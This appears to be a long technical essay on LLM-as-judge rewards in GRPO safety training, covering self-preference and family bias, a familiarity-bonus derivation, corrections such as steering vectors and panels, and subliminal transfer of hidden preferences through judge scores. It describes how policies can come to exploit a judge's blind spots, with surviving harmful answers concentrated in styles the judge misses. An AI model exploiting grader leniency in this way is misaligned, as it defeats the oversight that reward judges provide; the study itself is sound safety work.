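Because no rival model competes with the policy in GRPO, a bonus c that the judge adds to all eight answers cancels out:

Aᵢ = [(rᵢ + c) − (mean + c)] / std = (rᵢ − mean) / std

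A judge that recognised every answer as its own and gave them all the same bonus would therefore do no harm.

Recognition isn't that reliable, however, and a bonus for only some of the answers doesn't cancel. Suppose the judge gives graded scores, as *SIGMA*'s does, and eight equally harmful answers should each score 0.50. The judge recognises two of them and gives them 0.52. The mean is then 0.505 and the standard deviation about 0.0087, so those two answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a bonus of 0.2 instead of 0.02 would produce the same advantages. Even a tiny bias therefore determines the whole update when the answers are otherwise tied.

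With yes/no verdicts, a small bias usually has no effect, but it occasionally flips one. The earlier group had five safe answers scoring 1 and three harmful ones scoring −1. If the judge wrongly passes one of the harmful answers, six answers score 1 and two score −1, so the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and the standard deviation falls from 0.97 to 0.87.

| Answers | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage with one false pass |
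|---|---|---|
| Five safe answers | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| The harmful answer that the judge wrongly passes | −1.29 | +0.58 |
| The other two harmful answers | −1.29 | −1.73 |

Training now encourages the wrongly passed answer exactly as much as each safe one. It also encourages the safe answers less than it should, and discourages the other two harmful answers more.

A single error like this may not matter much over a whole run. If the judge passes this kind of harmful answer only occasionally, and the rest of the group stays the same, the −1.29 updates will outweigh the +0.58 ones. The average update becomes positive only when the judge passes more than about 69% of such answers. Scattered mistakes therefore tend to be outweighed, but mistakes concentrated in one style may not be. An average false-pass rate of 10% could mean that the judge passes 70% of one kind of harmful answer, which makes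 up an eighth of the total, and fewer than 2% of the rest.

That protection is absent when all eight answers are harmful, because correct verdicts on those groups produce no update to offset the effect of a false pass.

False passes also appear to do more damage than false fails. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic with GRPO-style groups. They corrupted the rewards, keeping the amount of error constant while varying the mix of false passes and false fails. The trained model was more accurate when more of the errors were false fails. Their explanation is that a false fail weakens the push towards correct answers, while a false pass promotes a wrong one.

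The same experiments showed how self-generated rewards can confirm the policy's own mistakes. In one common method, an answer earns a reward for matching the majority of the policy's answers, so a confident mistake gets a high score. Using a judge instead made the reward depend less on the policy's own votes overall, but it could still depend strongly on them when the answer was wrong. These experiments used arithmetic, so the results may not carry over to safety training. False fails are also a problem there because they can teach the policy to refuse harmless requests.

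### A familiarity bonus and the ideal policy

A familiarity bonus is never the same for all eight answers, since some are always more probable than others. A simple model shows where this leads. Suppose the judge adds b times the log-probability of an answer under the reference model to the true reward:

judged reward(y) = r(y) + b log π_ref(y)

Here y is an answer to a given prompt, r(y) is its true reward and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model writes it. A frozen self-judge has the same weights as the reference model, so b measures how strongly the judge favours answers it would be likely to write itself.

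Let π be the policy and β the weight of the KL penalty. Training tries to maximise the average, over the policy's answers, of

r(y) + b log π_ref(y) − β [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

Collecting the terms that contain π_ref gives

r(y) + (b + β) log π_ref(y) − β log π(y)

Maximising this average, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one, gives the ideal policy:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + b/β) × exp(r(y)/β)

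Without the bonus, b is zero and the exponent on π_ref is 1, so if two answers have the same true reward, the ideal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. The bonus raises the exponent above 1, which increases that ratio. With b = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.5, so if the reference model is four times as likely to write one of these answers as the other, the ideal policy is 4^1.5 = 8 times as likely to write it.

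This takes only a small bonus, with the more familiar answer getting 0.05 × log 4, or about 0.07, more reward than the other. A weaker KL penalty enlarges the effect. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the 4-to-1 ratio becomes about 23-to-1. This fits a more general result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that with low KL weights the ideal policy tends to be concentrated on a single high-reward region.

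Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, published the same derivation to explain why training on human preferences makes models less varied. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, and found that people gave higher helpfulness ratings to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimated strength of the preference was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These figures can't serve as values of b for a self-judge, because they come from human raters and are based on the average log-probability per token, whereas b here multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer.

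The derivation implies that the harmful answers that survive safety training will tend to be in the model's usual style. Suppose the starting model usually answers a jailbreak with cheerful numbered steps and occasionally with a short story, and both versions are equally harmful. If the numbered steps are four times as common as the stories before training, they become eight times as common in the ideal policy. Total harm can still fall sharply because the true reward favours safe answers, but the remaining harm will be concentrated in the style where the judge is most likely to miss it.

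The bonus can also help on prompts that the starting model usually refuses, because a refusal is the familiar answer and gets the higher bonus. The risk is greatest on prompts that the starting model usually answers harmfully. The KL penalty and the familiarity bonus both favour the old behaviour on these prompts. The KL penalty only pulls the policy back towards the reference model, but the bonus can make the policy write in its usual style even more often than before.

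This derivation is idealised. It assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the bonus grows linearly with log-probability. The second assumption can't hold for large differences, because real judges have limited scales. Two answers several hundred tokens long can easily differ by 40 in log-probability, so at b = 0.05 their bonuses would differ by 2, as much as the whole gap between a pass and a fail. The formula is therefore best for comparing answers that are about equally probable. GRPO also rescales the rewards in each group, so the effective ratio of b to β changes from prompt to prompt.

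### Correcting the judge or its input

The easiest correction to try is replacing two words in the answer with synonyms. Mahbub and Feng used an outside model to choose the words and their replacements, and human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. On reading-comprehension questions where the judge's own answer was wrong, accuracy rose from 61% to 64% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 27% to 34% for Mistral-Small-24B, so Mistral still chose its own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Accuracy over all questions rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, with the largest drop (2.8%) for DeepSeek-V3.

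Rewording could be done during training with one extra model call per answer. A run of *SIGMA*'s size would need about 114,000 rewordings, compared with roughly two million calls to the judge. But Mahbub and Feng altered only one answer in each pair, which put the judge's own answer at a relative disadvantage. In GRPO, the program would have to alter all eight answers. Rewording would then help only if it made them more equally familiar to the judge, which these experiments didn't test. It could also change what the judge is supposed to assess. Replacing the name of a chemical might make dangerous instructions harmless, and the policy would then be rewarded for text it hadn't written.

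A developer with access to the judge's weights can change its internal activations while it reads an answer. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three judges from other model families decided which of Llama's original votes were right. One method averaged the difference in activations between biased and unbiased decisions and added the result to the judge's activations as a *steering vector*. Another found a vector by optimisation. The paper also tested fine-tuning the judge with DPO.

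| Correction | Biased votes reversed | Correct votes for its own summary reversed | Correct votes for the other summary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by averaged difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The steering results are for vectors built without showing the judge who had written each summary. The vectors behind the 97% figure also reversed many correct votes. If the judge voted for its own summary 100 times, 30 of them wrongly, steering by averaged difference would correct 29 of the wrong votes but reverse 61 of the correct ones. The optimised vector would correct 29 and reverse 33, while DPO would correct about 15 and reverse 8. Of the three, only DPO would make these votes more accurate. Adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt corrected none of the biased votes.

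Steering would be easy to run during training, since adding a vector takes almost no compute and the developer already has a self-judge's weights. The developer could also train a DPO correction as a small, separate LoRA adapter and switch it on only for judging. But these corrections were derived from comparisons of news summaries. To correct single verdicts on safety, the developer would need labelled examples of harmful answers that the judge wrongly passes, and would have to check that the correction doesn't make the judge reject safe answers.

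Combining judges with different biases can partly cancel out their errors. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to adjust the results of comparisons by ten judges. The network receives numerical representations of the two competing answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can detect when a judge favours text that resembles its own answer. It then adjusts Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, to move each judge's ranking closer to the group's average.

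Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own models differed from the other judges' average by between −21% and +56%. Afterwards the range was −15% to +4%, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The method needs no human labels, but it assumes that the average is better than the individual judges. If most of them prefer long answers, the correction will push the others towards long answers too. It can also make an unusually accurate judge worse.

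This method doesn't suit GRPO, because it rates whole models from many comparisons, while GRPO needs a score for each answer from a single model. Majority voting fits better. Pombal and colleagues found that, on code, a vote among five judges from different families lowered the self-preference ratio from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some bias remained, partly because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Using five judges in training would require about five times as many judging calls and lose the memory savings that make a self-judge attractive.

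Tan and colleagues used an ensemble during training. They trained several policies together and rewarded each answer according to its support across the group, giving less weight to uncertain majorities. This performed 6.2% better than the best method that relied on a single policy's own answers, and 3.6% worse than training with true labels. At the end they merged the policies into one, so running the model took no more compute than before. But the method works by counting matching answers, which is straightforward in arithmetic and much harder for free-form replies to a harmful request.

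Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on texts that are especially familiar to it. This would take little extra computation with a frozen self-judge, because the training program already calculates each answer's probability under the reference model for the KL penalty. With several judges, a developer could reduce the weight of the self-judge's vote on the most familiar answers. With only one judge giving graded scores, the developer could estimate b from labelled answers and subtract the bonus from the reward. This correction follows from the derivation but is untested, and if the estimate of b is too high, the policy will earn extra reward for unfamiliar text.

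## Choosing a judge from the same model family or another

Rewording answers or steering the judge still leaves the reward dependent on one model's assessments of harm. A developer can also reconsider which model to use as the judge. The main options are a copy of the policy, a larger model from the same family, an unrelated model, or a panel of models from several families. A copy is inexpensive to use, but it shares the policy's blind spots. A less closely related judge should share fewer of them, although some evidence suggests that its rewards can be harder to learn from.

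### Does the reward need to come from a close relative?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers one argument for choosing a judge closely related to the policy. It studied reward models, which are language models fine-tuned on pairs of better and worse answers to output a number instead of a written verdict. The researchers used 17 of them to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The policy's average score on nine tasks started at 54.1. Decent reward models built from the policy's own model line raised it to around 60, and it made little difference which of them scored best on the benchmark. When the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead, the results were significantly worse, and loosening the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

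Tulu and Llama Instruct are both built on Llama 3.1 8B Base, so even the reward models that did badly came from the policy's family. If prompted judges behaved the same way, a larger model from that family could be as risky as an unrelated one.

But this may well not be true of prompted judges. A trained reward model's score comes from an output layer fitted to a particular set of answers, and the score may mean little for text unlike those answers. A prompted judge reads the answer as ordinary text and evaluates it by written instructions. Malik and colleagues also saw results drop when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. A prompted judge has no reward-model training, so this mismatch can't arise.

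Their other main experiment suggests that the problem develops during training. In it, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers written by the untrained Tulu policy, and benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. The mismatched reward models could therefore probably rank the policy's early answers, but became poor guides once training changed what it wrote. A prompted judge could fail in the same way, but these experiments didn't include one.

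Zhang and colleagues compared prompted judges in their work on *Grad2Reward*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, and varied the model that applied the rubrics.

| Judge during training | RaR-Medicine | HealthBench | RaR-Science | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.7 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 41.2 |
| Frozen copy (1.5B) | 35.5 | 44.5 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
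| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.6 | 45.3 | 43.1 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 | 43.7 | 43.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.3 | 45.9 | 43.5 | 55.4 |

The frozen copy came within two points of the best judge on every dataset. Averaged over the four datasets, it produced about 94% of the improvement that Qwen3-30B did, despite being a twentieth of the size. The Llama judge did about as well as the copy, so these results show no sign that a judge from another family makes training fail.

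The grader for these results was a Qwen3-30B model, which could have favoured a Qwen policy. A second grader, Mistral-Small, allows a rough check. On average, the self-judged Qwen policy improved by 10.3 points according to the Qwen grader and 7.5 according to Mistral. Llama-3.1-8B, which also trained with itself as judge, improved by 5.4 and 3.5 points respectively. The Qwen grader seems to give larger improvements for both families, so its higher figure for the Qwen policy may not reflect family preference.

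The rubrics also made judging easier by specifying what to look for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, a frozen copy of the policy had to decide without a rubric whether an answer was correct. Training on its verdicts raised scores by 2.0 to 2.5 points on three benchmarks (sentiment, intent and personal preferences) and lowered them by 2.7 points on a fourth, which tests humour detection. The method still had the second-best average rank of the eight compared.

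The best method kept the same frozen copy as judge but changed the questions it answered. For each pair of competing answers, the copy wrote small tests of which one the evidence supported, such as whether a speaker's tone matched the words "nice job", and then checked each test against the recording or text. Scores rose on all four benchmarks, by 3.2 to 30.7 points. Since the judge's weights were the same, a developer who is unhappy with a self-judge may gain more from better questions than from a different model. But the study didn't try an outside judge, which might also have benefited from better questions.

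### Which parts of judging a copy can do

A judge that works with rubrics may have to write the criteria as well as apply them, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, measured this while training Qwen3.6-27B to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. GPT-5.4 was the judge. It proposed criteria after reading the policy's attempts at a task, merged them into one list, and marked every attempt against the list. The reward was

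(criteria passed − criteria failed) / (criteria passed + criteria failed)

They then sent the same judging prompts to the policy's checkpoint from the previous training step, so the self-judge changed during training instead of staying frozen. They used GPT-5.4's output as the reference, so the results measure agreement with GPT-5.4, which may be wrong.

The policy was good at applying a list of criteria it was given. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts, while a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0%. Most of the policy's errors were lenient. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed.

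Gandhi and colleagues consider leniency the better kind of error, because it inflates scores and narrows the spread of rewards within a group without reordering the attempts. This only holds if the judge is equally lenient with every attempt. Suppose two attempts each fail two criteria out of six, so both should get 0.33. If the judge overlooks one failure in the first attempt, that attempt gets 0.67, and training will favour it even though it is no better than the second.

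When a judge gives only a yes/no safety verdict, no other criteria can offset a mistake. If it passed 30.4% of harmful answers and its errors were independent, it would pass at least one in a group of eight harmful answers about 94% of the time. The rate of lenient errors also rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of the run to 34.9% in the last. The judge, the attempts and the criteria all changed over that period, so it's hard to say whether the judge itself got worse.

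The policy was worse at writing criteria, producing only 21% of those that GPT-5.4 wrote. Two sensible judges will choose different criteria, but GPT-5.4 matched 43% of its own list when it wrote criteria for two attempts at the same task. When merging proposals, the policy kept most of the criteria that GPT-5.4 kept, but ended up with 15.3 per task instead of 6.3. Many of the extra ones were criteria that every attempt passed, which can't help GRPO tell attempts apart.

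Gandhi and colleagues also trained with the policy as its own judge. To counter its leniency, they let it reason before answering and had it mark each attempt three times, and they counted a criterion as passed only if all three verdicts agreed. A simpler version used neither the reasoning nor the repeated marking.

| Source of reward | AppWorld, normal tasks | AppWorld, harder tasks | Banking customer service |
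|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Software tests of success | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |
| Self-judge, with reasoning and three markings | 81.1% | 61.0% | 21.1% |
| Self-judge, simpler version | 79.3% | 54.3% | 18.6% |

The policy trained with the careful self-judge had nearly as high an average success rate as the one trained with GPT-5.4, but it was less reliable. On the harder tasks, it succeeded in all three attempts 36.9% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the policy trained with GPT-5.4.

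Repeated marking helps only to the extent that the judge's errors vary. If three verdicts were independent, requiring all three to be passes would cut a 30.4% false-pass rate to under 3%. The rate wouldn't fall at all if the judge made the same mistake every time, which is the more likely result of a blind spot in the weights.

These results suggest a compromise in which a stronger outside model writes the rubrics once and a frozen copy of the policy applies them. This would keep most of the calls in-house, but the outside model couldn't respond to new ways the policy fails, which is part of what GPT-5.4 did in *DRACO*.

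### The case for distance

A judge that makes different mistakes from the policy should be better at catching them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. One model solves a problem repeatedly until another, the verifier, accepts an answer. The *verifier gain* is

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct)

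Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it then accepts 54 right and 16 wrong, so 77% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points over the solver alone. If the verifier accepted only 20% of wrong answers, the gain would be 27 points.

Gains from checking answers were smallest when models checked their own, and generally largest when the solver came from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. For the strongest families tested, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, self-checking added almost nothing.

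Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. A model that misses a mistake on the first check will presumably tend to miss it again.

The same study also measured how similar different models' answers were by turning the answers into vectors and comparing them. The more alike the solver's and verifier's answers were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across families, the gain from verification fell as similarity rose. A judge from a different family is therefore not guaranteed to be useful if the two models have learned to answer in similar ways.

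I trust the direction of this result more than its size. A strong model makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, while the other families include weaker models that make obvious mistakes. Some of the apparent benefit of distance may therefore come from the mistakes being easier to spot, the same problem that Roytburg and colleagues found in studies of self-preference. However, the study also treats Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so some of its "cross-family" pairs are fairly closely related, which could make distance look less useful than it is. The study did not involve training or safety.

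### How much distance is enough?

A larger relative is an attractive middle option, since it may be a better judge without being an outsider. The panel study by Awuni and colleagues bears on it directly, because its judges never scored their own answers, only those of relatives and of other families. The researchers used models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families and collected 9,312 judgements on 194 prompts. For each family, they calculated

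lift = (support from the judge of the same family) − (average support from the other three judges)

where support is the average share of a comparison's credit that an answer receives, with half for a tie. Gemma's answers, for example, got 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from the others. All four families had a positive lift, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an overall average of 6.7. Smaller judges gave an overall lift of 4.6 points, so there is no sign that choosing a larger relative gets rid of family preference.

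Familiar wording may explain much of the preference for models in the same family. On average, judges gave each token of an answer from their own family about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this familiarity to their statistical model, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. They warn that this doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Something else could make text from the same family both more predictable and more appealing to the judge, and coefficients in this kind of statistical model can shift for purely mathematical reasons when a variable is added.

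If the lift does depend on familiarity, it won't cancel out in GRPO, for the same reason that a self-judge's familiarity bonus doesn't.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, looked at a less obvious kind of relationship, in which a model has learned from text written by the judge or its relatives. They trained two copies of a small "student" model, one on answers from GPT-4o and the other on answers from Gemini 1.5. Each of the two "teachers" then judged the students against each other. For each student, their score simplifies to

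(win rate from its own teacher − win rate from the other teacher) / (sum of the two win rates)

and the *preference leakage score* is the average over both students. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. Zero means that the two teachers agree on average.

They then replaced the judges with relatives of the teachers, or added a step between the judge and the student.

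| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

If the two win rates add up to 100%, these scores correspond to splits of roughly 62–38 for the same model, 54–46 for the same series and 51–49 for a different series. So the bias appears to fade quickly as models within a family become less closely related. But the different-series judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older and weaker. A judge that guessed at random would score about zero however closely related it was, so worse judging may explain part of the drop.

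The effect also depended on the pair of models. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 taught the same student, the score was −0.1%.

The most useful result for choosing a judge concerns indirect learning. A student that never saw the judge's text still got almost the full benefit, because its training data came from a model that had seen it. Models from different developers can be related in this way without outsiders knowing, since most developers don't publish their training data. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students, but a small classifier trained to identify the source of an answer was right 82% of the time, so the text did contain detectable traces.

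The traces seem to be partly stylistic. In a later test with a different judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Changing individual words cut it only to 11.2%.

Li and colleagues also used DPO to train students on the teachers' preferences between answers instead of on the teachers' own text, and the score was then only 5.2%. This setup is closer to training on a reward from an outside judge. The result suggests that the policy picks up some of the judge's preferences, but much less than it would from training on the judge's own text. Even this smaller effect is a reason not to use the training judge to measure the results.

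An unrelated judge has one further advantage, in that some hidden traits seem to pass between models only when they share a base.

### Mixing several families

A panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. If one of four judges favours the policy by 6.7 points and the other three are unbiased, their average score favours it by about 1.7 points. With yes/no verdicts, the benefit depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

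Suppose three judges each pass 20% of harmful answers and 95% of safe ones:

- If their errors are independent, a majority vote passes 10.4% of harmful answers.
- If they all miss the same answers, it still passes 20%.
- If an answer needs all three votes, and errors are independent, under 1% of harmful answers pass, but so do only 86% of safe ones.

The strict rule would therefore push the policy towards refusing harmless requests. In real panels, the judges' errors are neither fully independent nor identical, partly because judges from every family accept some of the same bad answers.

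Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different outcome from a panel balanced across the four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of that difference is favouritism. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the Gemma judge changed its winner 78.8% of the time, so it was mostly following position. Used alone, it disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons. Adding an unreliable judge for variety may do more harm than the family preference it was meant to correct.

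### Relatives as judges of safety

Most of the evidence above comes from chat, medicine, mathematics and software, where the judge evaluates whether an answer is good. Family preference could be stronger or weaker when the judge evaluates whether an answer is harmful. Models from one developer probably share some safety training, so a judge may approve a borderline answer from a model in its family because both learned the same policy on what is acceptable. That approval would be lenient by the standards of someone outside the family, even if the answer's style had no effect on it.

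*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed panel of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to judge answers to 500 prompts about early risks to children, such as a request for a message that would help an adult win a child's trust, or a child becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Each judge rates each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), and a threshold turns the result into a pass or a fail. The judges are told to ignore excuses such as a fictional setting if the answer still contains usable harmful content. The seven models tested failed on between 2% and 58% of prompts.

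GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, so it helped to grade its own answers. The two other judges limit the damage, but they don't remove it. A mixed panel also makes it possible to measure the leniency, by comparing judges on the same answers:

family leniency = (outsiders' failure rate − relative's failure rate on its family's answers) − (the same gap on other families' answers)

In an invented example, outside judges fail 10% of GPT-5.4's answers, while GPT-5.4 fails 6% of them. On other models' answers, the outside judges fail 30% and GPT-5.4 fails 28%. GPT-5.4 is therefore two points more lenient in general and four points more lenient towards itself, so only two points are family leniency. Without the comparison on other models' answers, all four points would look like favouritism.

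Human labels would help show which judge is right, but people disagree about these cases too. When a second parent independently labelled 30 of the *CAREBench* prompts, the two parents' verdicts matched on 78% of them. It would be very hard to confirm a leniency of two or three points without thousands of labels that noisy.

A more basic criticism of Anthropic's alignment evaluations is that Claude models grade much of the behaviour of other Claude models. If the whole family fails to recognise some kind of bad behaviour, the grader will miss it and the results will look reassuring. Anthropic's label tests can't rule this out because they change only the stated author.

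If a Claude judge is equally lenient towards two versions of Claude, its scores can still show which one behaves better. They are much weaker evidence that a Claude model is safer than a competitor's, or that its rate of bad behaviour is low in absolute terms. For those claims, a judge from another developer should grade at least some of the same transcripts, as in *SIGMA*.

### Money, licences and data

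The options also differ in what they require from the developer.

| Judge | Money | Licence | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Computing time for verdicts, with little or no extra memory | The policy's own terms | Stays with the developer |
| Larger relative | Hosting a bigger model, or fees | May differ from the policy's terms | Stays in-house if the weights are available |
| Unrelated model | Hosting or fees | May restrict training on its outputs | Goes to the provider if it is a hosted service |
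| Mixed panel | Roughly the sum of its members | Every member's terms apply | Goes to every outside provider used |

Gandhi and colleagues put the cost of judging 100 training steps at $1,607 with GPT-5.4 and $316 with the self-judge, or about 17 cents and 3 cents for each of the run's roughly 9,600 attempts. GPT-5.4 cost about 9 times as much per token read and 17 times as much per token written, but its total was only about 5 times as high because the self-judge reasoned at length and marked everything three times. For a run of this size, a more reliable policy may be worth the extra $1,300 or so.

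Hosting a larger judge from the same family mainly takes memory, about 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. A panel of judges is practical for testing but demanding for training. Three judges can grade seven models on *CAREBench*'s 500 prompts in about 10,500 calls if each gives one verdict per answer, whereas a three-judge version of *SIGMA*'s training run would need around six million.

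Licence terms can rule out an otherwise suitable judge. Providers of commercial models often forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and using a judge's verdicts as rewards may count as this. Some open-weight licences also set conditions on models trained with the licensed model's outputs. Terms can differ within a model family, so the developer needs to check those for the exact model and version.

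A hosted judge also receives every request and answer it scores. In safety training, these include harmful instructions and examples of how an unreleased model misbehaves, and they may include private text from users. The provider's filters might block some of the most harmful answers, leaving the training program without a verdict on them. If the program treated a missing verdict as a pass, the policy would earn reward for the worst answers. Running an unrelated open-weight model on the developer's own machines avoids both problems, but the developer needs enough memory to run it.

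## How a judge's scores can pass on hidden preferences

A judge that shares the policy's weights might also pass on preferences that have nothing to do with safety. This concern comes from research on *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mentions it. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same starting model, on the rest. The student names owls as its favourite animal more often than it did before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B.

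The effect rarely transfers between different models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because different models represent the same trait differently. The prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction, and the student learns a similar shift by imitating the teacher's numbers, but a different model doesn't learn that shift from them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that the effect disappears when training updates all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and usually disappears when the system prompt differs between training and testing.

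In all these experiments, the student imitates the teacher's text. In GRPO, the policy trains only on its own text and receives one number per answer from the judge, which gives the judge much less opportunity to pass on a trait.

### An animal-loving judge and a list of numbers

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's scores alone can pass on a hidden preference. The policies were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, given a preference for one animal through either a system prompt ("You love elephants") or fine-tuning on 400 examples. The policy wrote lists of invented words or lists of numbers such as 4.27. The format rules banned the animals' names, and any list that broke the rules got the lowest score in its group.

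The judge gave no verdict. The reward was the log-probability it assigned to the list:

reward = log p_judge(list | prompt)

The rest was ordinary GRPO, with eight lists per prompt, 80 training steps and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

A reward like this changes a policy in many ways that have nothing to do with animals, for example by making its lists shorter and more typical. Kim and Choi therefore trained policies in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but judges that favoured different animals, such as sloths and lemurs. They measured each policy's *preference margin*, the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 statements of preference. Transfer is half the difference between the two changes:

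S = ½ × [(change in margin under the sloth judge) − (change in margin under the lemur judge)]

In one set of eight Llama pairs, the margin fell by 0.59 under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge. Both policies moved towards lemurs, but the one with the sloth judge moved less, so S = ½ × (−0.59 + 0.77) = +0.09. Looking only at the policy with the sloth judge would have suggested that a judge that prefers sloths makes a policy favour lemurs.

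### Four stages between the judge and the answer

Kim and Choi break the process into four stages and argue that transfer can fail at any of them.

The first is *emission*, whether the judge's animal consistently affects the scores. It did in 45 of the 46 settings analysed. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges of numbers slightly favoured larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal but not on its real size.

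*Absorption* is whether those score differences would move this particular policy's preference. Suppose the sloth judge favours a certain list more than the lemur judge does. This matters only if making the list more likely also makes the policy more likely to name sloths. For the first update, approximately,

change in S ≈ learning rate × Σ d(c) × k(c)

where the sum runs over the lists c. Here d(c) is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges give a list, and k(c) is how much the list's log-probability rises as the policy's weights move towards preferring sloths. If one list has d = 0.1 and k = 2, and another has d = 0.1 and k = −2, their contributions cancel. A judge can therefore show its preference clearly in its scores without passing it on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found something similar in ordinary subliminal learning,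 where the teacher's prompt could be roughly recovered from the data even when the student hardly changed.

In the third stage, *transfer*, these small pushes add up over the whole run. The policies' lists change during training, so a push that starts in the judge's direction can later reverse. The last stage, *behaviour*, concerns whether the new preference affects the policy's answers.

The account explains past results better than it predicts new ones. Across 35 settings, absorption correlated with transfer at 0.49 when it was measured before training and averaged over several versions of each judge. But when Kim and Choi used absorption to predict which settings would show significant transfer, they were right 57% of the time, less often than if they had predicted no significant transfer in every setting (61%).

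### A reliable effect, but a very small one

Kim and Choi tested 48 settings, combining two models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because the untrained policy broke the format rules too often. Transfer appeared in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in twenty such findings should be a false positive. One more setting narrowly missed that limit but met their looser 10% criterion. In all 18, the policy shifted toward the judge's preference, and six of the 18 used only numbers. In one, the policy's invented words included "slithery" and "squishy", which hint at the slug in that pair, but the other 17 results don't depend on it.

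The average transfer in these 18 settings was 0.035. Because S is half the difference between the two policies, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs from one policy to the other by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one policy gives the two names equal probability, the other splits them roughly 52 to 48.

Kim and Choi sampled the policy's actual answers in 12 settings and could barely detect an effect. In two settings, the policy's choice moved towards the judge's animal by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, and in a third it moved 0.6 points the other way. None of these changes is significant after correcting for the number of tests. Longer training did not necessarily increase transfer either. In one setting that they extended to 160 steps, transfer peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end.

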